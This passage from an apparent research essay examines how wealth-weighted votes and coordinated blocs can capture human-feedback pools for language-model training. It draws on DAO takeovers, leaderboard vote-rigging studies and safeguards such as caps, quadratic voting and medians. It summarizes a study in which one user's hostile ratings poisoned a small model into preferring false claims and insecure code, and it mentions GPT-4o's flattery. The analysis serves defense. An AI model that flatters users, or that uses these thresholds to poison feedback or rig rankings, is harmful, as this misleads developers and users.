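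Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to training in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. Several groups tell a provider what they want, and the provider tunes one model to maximize their total benefit while keeping it close to the starting model. If influence were free, each group could gain by exaggerating its preferences, so the provider charges each group for the losses it imposes on the others.

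In a simplified case, one group would gain $10 from a formal model, and another would gain $6 from a casual one. The provider trains the formal model and charges the first group $6. If the second group claimed a gain of $12, it would get the casual model but pay $10 for something worth $6 to it. The charge gives groups a reason to report honestly, but it doesn't give them equal influence, because a wealthy group can honestly report a larger dollar gain than a poorer group even if it cares less about the benefit.

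A labeling project could also weight raters by stake, as Bittensor weights its validators, or ask every rater for the same refundable deposit. With equal deposits, every rater's judgment would count equally, but people who couldn't spare the money couldn't take part.

### Whether richer and poorer people want different answers

Wealth-related weights change what a model learns only if wealth is related to preference, as the covariance formula showed. The available evidence is mostly about how people use language models rather than what they prefer. In *The AI Gap* (2025), Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy surveyed 1,000 people from different socioeconomic backgrounds and collected 6,482 of their prompts. People of higher status tended to write shorter, more abstract requests. People of lower status used more concrete language and more often treated the model like a person, for example by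 greeting or thanking it.

These differences could affect training even if everyone agreed on which answers were good. If wealthier people supply more of the prompts, the model is trained more on their topics and their way of asking. But people who write short prompts may not want short answers, and people who thank a chatbot may not want it to be chatty.

PRISM records people's ratings of competing answers together with details such as education and employment, but not their income. Education is a poor substitute, since a retired builder may be much richer than a graduate student. No study appears to have measured whether wealth predicts which of two answers people choose, so even the direction of any bias is unknown.

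The effect of unequal weights depends on how much the groups' preferences differ. Suppose wealthier people are 20% of users but have 60% of the weight. Weighting then shifts measured support for an answer by 0.4 times the gap between the two groups. A gap of 5 percentage points would shift it by 2 points, which could change the result only if support were almost evenly split. On questions about tax or debt, where the gap might be 50 points, the shift would be 20 points.

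Researchers could measure these gaps by showing the same pairs of answers to people with different incomes. They would need about 1,600 people in each income group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap on a single pair. PRISM would not allow this comparison even if it included income data, because its participants wrote their own prompts and so rarely judged the same answers.

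## How organized groups capture a feedback pool

A small group can decide what a model learns about a topic if its members all vote the same way while everyone else is divided or absent. Groups have used this tactic to win control of stake-weighted systems worth millions of dollars. The evidence on language models comes from experiments and simulations in which coordinated feedback changed small models that had no protection against it.

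### How large a bloc has to be

Suppose a bloc always picks answer A, while everyone else picks A with probability p, which is below one half. If the bloc casts a fraction s of the weight, A's weighted share is s + (1 − s)p. This is more than one half when

s > (1/2 − p) / (1 − p)

If p is 0.4, the bloc needs just over 16.7% of the weight cast. The threshold is low because the other votes largely cancel out. Of every 100 other votes, 60 go to B and 40 to A, so 20 votes from the bloc, or 16.7% of the new total of 120, create a tie.

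Low participation lowers the threshold further. The right-hand column shows the share of all weight, used or unused, that the bloc needs if only 10% of the weight outside it is used.

| Others' chance of picking A | Bloc's share of weight cast | Bloc's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.45 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.40 | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.20 | 37.5% | 5.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 9.1% |

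At these thresholds A only ties with B, but a little more weight can make the model strongly favor A. If p is 0.4, a bloc with 25% of the weight cast raises A's share to 55%. With equal starting odds and a penalty strength of 0.1, the tuned model would then produce A 88% of the time.

A bloc can also supply most of the comparisons on a narrow topic while making up a tiny share of the whole dataset. If 200 of a million comparisons concern a rare disease, a group that adds 300 more supplies 60% of the comparisons about that disease but only 0.03% of the total. If the other raters pick A 40% of the time, 50 extra comparisons favoring A would be enough to put it ahead. The number needed depends on how much the reward model also learns from similar topics, where the bloc may have submitted no comparisons.

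### What votes cost

The cheapest way to gain influence depends on how the system weights votes.

| Route | Votes weighted by stake | Every account counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Buying stake | Expensive, but the buyer can resell it | No effect |
| Borrowing or renting stake | Can be very cheap | No effect |
| Paying voters | Cheap if a few people hold most of the votes | Cost rises with the number of voters |
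| Recruiting volunteers | Weak unless they are wealthy | Cheap for a popular cause |
| Opening many accounts | No effect | Cheap unless accounts are hard to get |

Buying stake can pay off quickly. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024), a survey, describes an attacker who bought 4% of the tokens of the project Yuan Finance and used them to pass a proposal that handed over control. The attacker then created an almost unlimited number of new tokens and used them to drain the pools where people traded the token.

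Renting votes costs far less than buying tokens. LobbyFi, an online marketplace, sells the use of token holders' votes in Arbitrum, a DAO that runs a blockchain network. CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reports that in April 2025 someone paid about $10,000 for the votes of tokens worth more than $6.5 million, or about 0.15% of the tokens' value. The votes went to a candidate for a committee post paying nearly $100,000 over a year. According to *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, they lifted the candidate into the top five, short of the top-three place needed to win.

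In a separate test, the security firm blockful bought votes for itself in an election to Arbitrum's Security Council, which can make emergency changes to the network. It paid 1.4 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and announced the purchase within minutes. After the announcement, delegates who had held back some of their votes used them to push blockful out of the winning places. One participant pointed out that a real attacker might give no warning. Blockful's *Governance Security* estimates that a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million tokens, worth $8.5 million.

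Colebrander and Nave, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, report that supporters of vote-buying markets see them as a way to use idle votes and raise turnout. But someone who rents votes has no reason to care what happens to the token's price. This removes the usual justification for weighting votes by stake, that the people with the most votes have the most to lose.

Some groups pay voters directly. In 2021, someone proposed taking over Venus, a lending service, and promised supporters $29 million in tokens. The proposal won a majority, but a veto holder canceled it (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, 2026). *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) points out that a briber must reach many people when voting power is widely spread, but only a few when it is concentrated. In the median DAO, where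 two delegates together hold a majority, one or two payments could be enough.

When every person's vote counts equally, a group gains influence by adding voters, however little stake they hold. If 10,000 people each vote once and 40% of them pick A, a bloc needs just over 2,000 more votes for A to win. A popular cause might find that many volunteers for free, and someone with automated accounts might need only an afternoon to add the votes. A company could also pay about 2,000 real people $5 each, for a total of about $10,000. Stake weighting would stop the fake accounts, but the same $10,000 could rent the votes attached to millions of dollars of stake.

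### The takeover of Steem

In March 2020 one voter gained control of nearly the whole committee that ran Steem, the blockchain behind Steemit. The committee could block users and reverse transactions. Each token holder could vote for up to 30 candidates and give each of them their full voting weight. The 21 candidates with the most weight took the seats, and 17 of them had to approve any change. The side with the most weight could therefore win every seat without holding a majority of the tokens.

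The dispute began in February, when Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, bought the company behind Steemit along with more than 60 million tokens. Members feared that he would absorb Steem into Tron, and the committee froze his tokens. On March 2, three cryptocurrency exchanges, one of them Sun's own, locked up customers' tokens and used them to vote for his candidates. The new committee then unfroze Sun's tokens. One large holder discovered that an exchange had used almost a million of his tokens to vote against the side he supported.

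In *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, Li, Xu and Duan (2023) reconstructed daily election results from August 2018 to July 2020. They removed each voter's votes in turn and counted how many seats changed hands. Before February 2020, no single voter could change more than about 20% of the seats. In March that figure jumped to nearly 100%, and one voter continued to dominate the committee for months.

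The share of tokens locked up for voting rose from about 50% to 65% that month. Li and colleagues suggest the takeover may have used about 15% of all tokens. But Sun's opponents were also buying and locking up tokens, so some of the increase was probably theirs.

Sun's opponents won back half of the top 20 seats, then lost them again. Each side used control of a committee to punish the other. On March 20, Sun's opponents launched a copy of the blockchain, called Hive. They gave its new tokens to Steem's holders but excluded Sun's stake and people who had voted for his candidates. In May, Steem's new committee ordered the seizure of about 23 million tokens, worth $5 million, from 65 accounts.

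The exchanges had great influence because they controlled the votes of customers who had no say in how those votes were used. A labeling company could be in a similar position if it supplied hundreds of raters and told them all how to judge a topic. The developer would see hundreds of separate raters, but the model would be learning only the company's opinion. Steem's unhappy users copied the blockchain and left, but a model's users could do the same only if the developer had released the model for download.

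### The Compound vote

In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys narrowly won a vote to move 499,000 tokens, worth about $24 million, from Compound's treasury into an investment product it had designed. According to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024), the result was 682,191 votes to 633,636. Compound has 10 million tokens in all, including those in the treasury, so the votes cast represented about 13% of all tokens, and the winning side used less than 7%.

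The group, led by a trader known as Humpy, had tried twice before. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues report that after the group's first attempt in May, a security adviser found 325,000 tokens that seemed to belong to the campaign. This was less than half the voting power the group eventually used. Pahari and colleagues identified 29 addresses that had obtained more than 560,000 tokens through four exchanges and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound's own lending service.

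More than 80% of the votes in favor arrived in the last 34 minutes. Until then the proposal had fewer than 119,000 votes and looked certain to fail, and opponents had little time to respond when that changed. Pahari and colleagues also blame apathy, saying that fewer people opposed each new proposal. But alextnetto.eth and colleagues report that the final proposal drew 50,000 more votes against it than the second one, which suggests that surprise mattered more.

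Equal weighting might not have stopped the group. blocmates' *The A-Z of Compound Finance's Latest 'Governance Attack' Allegations* (2024) reports that about 35 addresses voted for the proposal and 22 against, so the proposal would also have passed with one vote per address. But if one person controlled all 29 addresses that Pahari and colleagues identified, one vote per person would have defeated it by about 22 to 7.

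Humpy rejected the accusation of theft and said the investment included safeguards. The trading firm Wintermute had already questioned these safeguards, pointing out that the DAO could not get its tokens back unless the Golden Boys cooperated. The group would also have controlled the voting power of the invested tokens, making later votes easier to win. This would have raised its share of all tokens from 6% to 11%, according to calculations by alextnetto.eth and colleagues.

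Compound's token fell by nearly 7% in the day around the result, so the group lost about $2 million on the tokens it had bought. That loss was small compared with the $24 million it was about to control. Han, Lee and Li's theory predicts trouble in a case like this, because the group had enough tokens to win but too few to bear most of the damage.

The transfer never took place, and Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) lists the proposal as canceled. The group agreed to a truce in return for a program that would pay large token holders, and Compound appointed someone with the power to veto proposals. It also assigned 300,000 treasury tokens to selected delegates, partly as a counterweight to large holders. DL News' *Compound DAO rejects proposal to recall $13m voting power from special delegates* reports that a later attempt to take these tokens back failed, with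 almost 70% of the votes against it. Delegates who benefited from the arrangement were among those who voted to keep it, so Compound had created a second bloc with an interest in preserving its own power.

Pahari and colleagues examined 48 DAOs and found seven, including Uniswap, with the same combination of weaknesses as Compound. They also reviewed ten earlier attacks in which someone acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, each because a trusted person or group could block the result.

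In a DAO, members can at least watch the votes arrive and try to organize a response. Raters normally can't see one another's choices, so only the developer could notice that a bloc was outvoting the rest.

### What one user's ratings did to a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could change a model for everyone. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate the model's answers but not edit the answers or the training data. In the main experiments, the researchers tuned Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 feedback examples. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public dataset.

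One goal of the attack was to make the model accept false claims about an invented animal. Given a true and a false statement, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and between 51% and 65% afterward, depending on the version of the attack. Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version reduced the model's accuracy to about chance, while the stronger one made it prefer the false claim. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer checking only overall ability would probably have missed the problem.

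The attack was much less effective when the model answered in its own words. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples in total, answers about the animal and about false financial news changed little after training, even when the attacker supplied 40% of the data. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, only 16% of the answers were false.

Insecure code was an exception. With the original 200 hostile examples, 60% of the model's programs contained the security flaw the attacker wanted. The researchers suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an answer stayed rare after tuning if the starting model almost never produced it.

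The attack's effect also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO instead, the attack produced false choices in 11% of the multiple-choice tests and false answers in 5% of the open-ended ones. These figures are far lower than the 51% to 65% in the main experiment, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' effects comparable.

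The most worrying result is that hostile feedback worked even when heavily diluted. In the test with false financial news, the model chose the false statement 34% of the time without hostile feedback, and 73% of the time with 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The attacker supplied only 1% of the data but probably almost all of the feedback on that piece of news. As with the rare disease, the bloc's share of the relevant judgments mattered more than its share of the total. The experiment did not test whether the attack would still work if many honest users rated answers to the same question.

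Large developers usually train much larger models than those in this setup, and they can filter suspicious prompts, limit how much data each user supplies and combine ratings with other training signals. Hillel and colleagues could not test these safeguards. A single user could easily submit 100 ratings, but a developer might also easily detect 100 similar ratings from one account if it still knows which account they came from.

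The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o suggests that users' ratings can change a commercial model, but nobody had organized those users. The experiment shows what one hostile user can do to a small model. Neither is a case of an organized group capturing a deployed model.

### Manipulating public leaderboards

Public leaderboards offer a larger test of coordinated voting. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It ranks the models using the Bradley–Terry formula, as a reward model ranks answers, and gives every vote equal weight. A high rank attracts publicity and customers, so companies have a reason to cheat. Researchers studied coordinated voting on the site using records of past votes, without interfering with the live site.

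*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attacks on a leaderboard with 1.7 million votes. The researchers could identify which model had written an answer with more than 95% accuracy, so hiding the models' names gave little protection. Raising a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, or less than 0.2% of the total. But the leaderboard chooses models at random, so the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to get enough chances to vote for the right one. Models near the bottom needed about 30% as many votes to move a few places, because they had received fewer honest votes.

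Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that rigging votes between other models can raise a model's rank much more efficiently than rigging only the votes that include it. All the scores depend on one another, so a vote that lowers a rival's score can help a model that wasn't in the comparison. In their simulations, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. A reward model's scores are connected in the same way, so a bloc might be able to favor an answer without rating it.

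Newer work suggests that the problem affects many models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Adding fewer than 2,000 votes could often raise a model by two or three places. With up to 10,000 added votes, some models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten.

Fleisig and colleagues moved one model from 19th place to fourth in the ranking by adding ten copies of a carefully chosen second model, without changing any rater's preferences. They also raised models' ranks by adding genuine votes on prompts in languages those models handled well. These tactics work because the Borda count depends on which rival models and topics appear in the data. An organized group could therefore influence training by choosing what people judge, even if every rater answered honestly.

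In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) needed the fewest votes to change a leaderboard. They could replace the top model in a set of 57,477 votes by reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of votes can change the top ranks.

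These results are less alarming for preference training than for leaderboards. A few votes can change the winner only when two models are almost tied (the top row of the bloc-size table, where p is close to one half). Reversing a tiny difference in scores changes the ranking on a leaderboard, but it would hardly change a language model tuned on those scores. If one answer led another by 0.01 points, a model with equal starting odds and a penalty strength of 0.1 would choose the leading answer only 52.5% of the time. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required a lead too large to be explained by sampling error, they had to change 13 times as many votes on average. Reversing the top result in another dataset, MT-Bench, took 46 of its 3,355 votes, or 1.4%.

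In January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, since a careful attacker would try to vote like an ordinary user. The site already used bot detection and limits on voting, and was adding logins. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* acknowledges that such measures could not fully stop a wealthy attacker from hiring real people to vote.

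A developer's feedback pool would be harder to attack than a leaderboard in some ways. Leaderboard scores are public, so attackers can see whether their votes are working, while people rating a chatbot may wait months for a new model and never learn whether their ratings reached it. Paid raters also usually can't choose their own prompts, but users who click on a preferred answer in a public chatbot can, so their feedback is more like a leaderboard vote.

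### Groups that coordinate their data

Users can coordinate their data without intending to cheat. Researchers call it algorithmic collective action when users agree to change the data they give a platform to influence what its algorithm learns. Hardt and colleagues introduced a theory of this in 2023. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) describes the basic model, in which a fraction of users agrees on one rule for changing its data, everyone else behaves as usual, and the platform trains on the mixture. The bloc-size formula is a simple case in which the rule is "always pick A".

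*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to organized groups. In its model, a group's members pool their data to work out which strategy will have the most effect. A group with the same share of users has more members on a larger platform, and so more data to learn from.

Opposing groups can partly cancel each other out. In the earlier example with p at 0.4, suppose a second bloc with 10% of the weight always picks B. The first bloc then needs just over 23.3% of the weight instead of 16.7%. Groups with different aims may interact less predictably. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that, in recommendation systems and language models that classify text, a group's success depended on the other group's size, strategy and goals as well as its own. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic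 Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how a group can estimate its likely influence while knowing only part of what other groups are doing.

The settings studied in this work differ from preference training. Most are systems that classify or recommend items, and the platform usually trains on whatever users provide. A developer that removes unusual feedback would weaken the effect, but might also remove the judgments of honest people who disagree with the majority.

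### When organizing becomes capture

A patient group might ask its members to rate a chatbot's answers about their disease. If few other people rated these answers, the group could supply most of the feedback. That alone would not make its influence illegitimate. Its members know what the disease is like and would suffer most from bad advice, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey's argument supports giving them more weight than people with little at stake.

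The most useful test of capture is whether a group's members report their own judgments. Patients who read each answer will sometimes disagree with one another, and will reject a badly written answer even if it supports their cause. A bloc that always picks A supplies no information about the answers, because its members would vote the same way without reading them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly contrasts authentic participation with artificial and sometimes malicious data, in a study of listeners who coordinate changes to their playlists to influence music recommendations.

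A sincere group can still mislead a developer by hiding how many people it represents or who is paying them. The Golden Boys may have believed that their investment would benefit Compound, and they followed its voting rules. But they cast their votes from many addresses, too late for most opponents to respond. An openly organized patient group would let the developer count its members, learn who funds it and ask other patients whether they agree.

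The group's influence should also be limited to questions where its members have special knowledge or a special stake, such as which side effects are tolerable. If members gave high ratings to every answer that recommended an unproven drug, the model could learn to recommend it to people outside the group. If the drug's manufacturer had paid for those ratings, this would be capture even though every rater was a real patient with a single account.

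## Rules that limit the influence of money and of groups

No rule for combining judgments protects against rich voters, fake accounts, organized groups and overbearing majorities all at once. Rules that reduce the power of money work only if the system can link accounts that belong to the same person. Rules that protect minorities can also help a small group impose its views on everyone else.

### Why flatter weights need identity checks

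Weight proportional to stake is the only rule under which dividing tokens among accounts makes no difference. Holders gain by splitting their tokens if an account's votes grow more slowly than its balance, and by pooling them if votes grow faster. Under square-root weights, 10,000 tokens give 100 votes in a single account, but 1,000 votes when split evenly among a hundred accounts, each with 100 tokens and 10 votes.

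Charging a fee for each account makes splitting less profitable but doesn't stop it. Bennett and colleagues worked out the attacker's best strategy under square-root weights. If each account costs c tokens to set up and vote with, the attacker should leave c tokens in each one, which gives

votes = tokens / (2√c)

With a fee of 1 token per account, someone with 10,000 tokens gets the most votes, 5,000, by opening 5,000 accounts. Raising the fee to 4 tokens halves the maximum to 2,500 votes, which is still 25 times what an honest holder of the same number of tokens gets with one account. Whatever the fee, someone who splits their tokens this way doubles their votes by doubling their tokens, just as they would if votes were proportional to stake.

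Square-root weights can even make attacks cheaper, because an attacker can split tokens across many accounts, while honest voters who keep theirs in one account lose most of their votes. Bennett and colleagues tested this on the ten most recent votes in each of five DAOs. To match all the votes cast in an average Uniswap decision, an attacker would have needed $302.6 million under ordinary stake weighting but only about $75,000 under square-root weights. With the same $75,000 in a single account, the attacker would have had 1/259 of the necessary votes. This is a worst case, since it assumes that nobody else splits their tokens or turns out to stop the attack, but opponents would need to be thousands of times stronger to make up the difference.

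A flatter rule therefore needs some way to tell that two accounts belong to one person, as does a fee that rises with the number of accounts a person opens. Proof-of-personhood services try to give each person a single credential, using biometric scans, social connections or evidence of identity from other sources. Bennett and colleagues point out that these services can invade privacy, exclude people who can't or won't enroll, and fail when people sell their credentials. If credentials sold for $20 each, 2,000 extra votes would cost $40,000, which is little compared with a treasury worth millions.

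Bennett and colleagues recommend combining rules. For example, a proposal might have to win a vote weighted by tokens and also either win a second vote with flatter weights or get the support of a minimum number of verified people. An attacker would then have to defeat both safeguards. But anyone who controls either vote can block a change that most people want.

### Caps on any one participant

The simplest way to limit a large holder's influence is to ignore any stake above a certain amount. Lui and Sun tested this on their Bittensor records by counting each wallet's stake only up to the 88th percentile, so that the 12% of wallets with the most stake all counted equally. The cap raised the share of a typical subnet's wallets needed to form a majority from 1–2% to about 20%, with similar results for daily, weekly and monthly records. Gentler rules, such as using the logarithm of stake, only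 doubled or tripled the number of wallets needed.

Lui and Sun estimate that large holders would lose 22%, but the very largest would lose far more. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, so the next 11% held at most 10%. The cap could therefore be no higher than about a hundredth of the top wallets' average stake, and those wallets would lose about 99% of their voting weight.

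People with large stakes would have a strong reason to evade the cap, and Lui and Sun did not test for evasion. Someone with 100 times the permitted stake could divide it among 100 wallets and keep every vote. The improvement from 1–2% to 20% is what the cap would achieve if nobody reacted to it.

A cap works better in a feedback pool whose developer knows who the raters are. In the earlier example, one rater supplied 2,000 comparisons and 99 others supplied 20 each. If the developer capped each rater's total weight at that of 100 ordinary comparisons, the busiest rater's share would fall from 50.3% to 4.8%, and the effective number of raters would rise from 3.9 to 87. However, the data would be about as precise as 2,180 comparisons instead of 3,980. A limit on how much each person can submit, like PRISM's limit of six conversations, has a similar effect without wasting anyone's work.

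### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, people buy votes from a budget of credits, and buying v votes on one question uses v² credits. One vote uses 1 credit and ten use 100, with the tenth alone adding 19. People keep buying until the next vote uses more credits than it is worth to them, so someone who cares ten times as much should buy about ten times as many votes. Bennett and colleagues cite a proof by Lalley and Weyl that charging for votes this way best reveals how strongly people care, provided each person has one verified account.

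If everyone receives the same number of credits and can't buy more, wealth gives no advantage. Organizers still have to check identities, and Gitcoin's *quadratic voting* lists methods ranging from government ID to membership rolls.

Groups can avoid the rising price of votes under quadratic voting by trading votes. Suppose 100 friends each have 100 credits, and each cares about a different question. Acting alone, each could cast 10 votes on their own question. If they all spend one credit on every question instead, each question gets 100 votes from the group for the same total cost. Quadratic voting can therefore strengthen a coordinated group, even when every member is a real person, although it weakens a determined individual.

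Quadratic pricing, which charges the square of the number of votes bought, can also discourage the best-informed people from buying votes. Benhaim, Falk and Tsoukalas show this in *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (2025), using a model in which all voters want the right answer but some are more likely to know it. Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time, another is right 60% of the time, and the right answer is worth 10 credits to each. If the less accurate voter has bought one vote, the other needs two to overrule it. Overruling it would raise the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3 credits. At a fixed price of 1 credit per vote, two votes cost 2 credits, so the better-informed voter buys them. Under quadratic pricing they cost 4, so that voter stays out and the group is right only 60% of the time.

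This bad outcome is possible under quadratic pricing but not certain, because the group could also settle on letting the better-informed voter decide. Quadratic pricing has an advantage in groups of three because taking control costs more, which makes an outcome where everyone casts one vote harder to upset. But neither pricing rule can beat giving three equally well-informed voters one vote each. When two voters are each right 60% of the time, selling votes can improve on equal votes only if the third is right more than 69% of the time.

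Benhaim and colleagues conclude that the best rule depends on how stakes and information are distributed among voters. Quadratic voting therefore suits disagreements about taste better than questions of fact. A developer could give each rater the same number of credits to spread over many comparisons, which would add information about how strongly raters feel that ordinary choices leave out. But raters would need more time for each judgment, and a group could still coordinate how its members use their credits.

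### Equal weight and random selection

Giving each rater the same total weight stops the most active raters from dominating, but it doesn't correct for who joined the pool. Sortition, the method used to choose citizens' assemblies, addresses this by picking people at random while meeting quotas for characteristics such as age and education.

Suppose a pool has 900 graduates and 100 non-graduates, but the two groups are equally common in the population. A balanced panel of 100 would take 50 from each group, giving each graduate a 5.6% chance of selection and each non-graduate a 50% chance. A developer could train only on the panel, or keep all 1,000 people and weight them by these chances, so that each non-graduate counted nine times as much as each graduate. The weighted pool's effective number of raters would be 360, far below 1,000 but still more than the panel's 100.

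In the reweighting experiment described earlier, Sana and colleagues tried both methods on 1,394 raters from PRISM. Their selection procedure uses the lottery that meets the quotas and makes the lowest chance anyone has of being picked as high as possible. They trained one model on all 57,750 comparisons, a second on the same comparisons with weights, and a third on the 5,737 comparisons from one panel of 145 raters.

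To compare the models, GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of the experiment's 75 principles, then ranked the models' answers five times. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the reweighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, and the panel version beat it 61.8% of the time. The reweighted version's advantage is small but probably not due to chance in the rankings, since the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 50.6% to 53.4%.

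The larger gain is surprising because the loss from training on a panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, equals the reweighted loss. The panel's advantage must come from something else, such as a lucky draw or the way training used the smaller dataset. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, so their confidence intervals don't show how much results would vary between panels.

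Every model received the same number of training updates, so the model trained on the full pool went through its data twice, while the panel model went through its much smaller dataset about 20 times. A third dataset, with 230 raters whom PRISM had labeled representative of the United States, was also small, and it too produced better results than either version of the full pool. This suggests that repetition may have helped.

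Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by cutting training on the smaller datasets until those models had changed about as much as the others. The ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank modestly. But training the panel model still took more than 12 passes through its data, so the comparison doesn't establish whether choosing a panel works better than reweighting.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members were based in the United States. That may not have mattered for most of the 75 principles, but it could matter a lot for questions about guns or health insurance.

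Sortition limits the influence of people who supply a lot of data, but it creates a new reason to lie. In the example with graduates, a fake rater who claimed not to have a degree would get nine times the weight of one who claimed a degree. An organized group could also flood the pool of volunteers. If its members made up 30% of the volunteers in every category, they would make up about 30% of the panel. Inviting people at random from the whole population would prevent this, but it would cost more, and many people would decline.

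### Medians and honest reporting

A rater who makes hundreds of choices between pairs of answers can exaggerate a preference, which isn't possible with a single choice. Someone who slightly prefers longer answers might honestly choose them 60% of the time. If they chose the longer answer every time, they would appear to care far more about length and would shift an averaged reward model further toward long answers.

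A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others do. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues prove that two earlier methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One of them tries to maximize raters' average benefit, but in the worst case a single strategic rater can make its result almost as bad as possible. In the paper's example, this rater disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

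Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that prevents all such manipulation (a "strategyproof" method) can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit with k raters, or 10% with ten raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly when everyone else disagrees with that person, and the second does badly when both options are nearly worthless.

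They propose using medians and accepting a small remaining incentive to lie. The method estimates how much each rater likes each feature of an answer, then takes the median for every feature. Suppose five raters value an extra hundred words at −0.5, −0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 1.0. The average is 0 and the median is −0.2. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 5, the average rises to 0.8 but the median doesn't change. That rater can change the median only by reporting a value below −0.2, which would move it further from the rater's true value of 1.0.

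The method also allows for error in each rater's estimated values by choosing the model that does best under the most pessimistic plausible medians. Raters may still gain by lying because of these errors, but the limit on that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the limit.

Honest raters pay for this protection with less accurate results. Ignoring constants and how well the data cover the possible answers, the loss of average benefit is at most

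√(d / k) + k√(d / n)

where d is the number of features. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, a developer would need four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The factor of k in that term remains even if all raters want exactly the same thing.

These results assume that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. In real answers, changing one feature usually changes others. For example, adding a warning also makes the answer longer. Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on a language model.

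A median also limits what a group can do. If 20 of 100 raters report extreme values, they can move the median only to about the 63rd percentile of the honest raters' values. With an average, the shift would keep growing as they exaggerated. But a group controls the median completely if it has more than half of the raters or, for Bittensor's median, more than half of the stake.

The more serious problem is that the median method can override minorities who honestly care a great deal. In the earlier example, 20 students would each gain 10 units from seeing information about a grant, while 80 people would each lose 1. The average is a gain of 1.2, but the median is a loss of 1, so the median method would leave the information out. The accuracy guarantee relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which would not happen here.

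Park and colleagues try to preserve strength of preference while discouraging misreporting. Raters state how much they like each answer as a set of probabilities, and a system of charges makes honesty their best policy. Like the auction-style charges proposed for groups that want different models, this method requires raters to care about the final result and to accept paying for their influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications.

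### Agreement across opposing groups

Another approach is to reward answers approved by people who usually disagree with one another. The best-known example is Community Notes, which adds users' corrections and context to misleading posts on the social network X. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm.

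Users rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm then looks for numbers that best explain all the ratings, using the formula

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to give high ratings, and iᵤ is how generously user u rates. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note in the main disagreement among raters, and iₙ is the note's helpfulness after removing the other effects. Under the basic rule, X publishes a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

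Suppose the algorithm has placed two camps at +1 and −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for everyone. A note that averages 0.7 in each camp has a helpfulness of 0.5, and X publishes it. A note that averages 1.0 in the first camp and 0.1 in the second has a helpfulness of 0.35, which is too low for X to publish it. X still would not publish the second note if 80% of the raters belonged to the first camp, even though its average rating would then be 0.82, compared with 0.7 for the first note.

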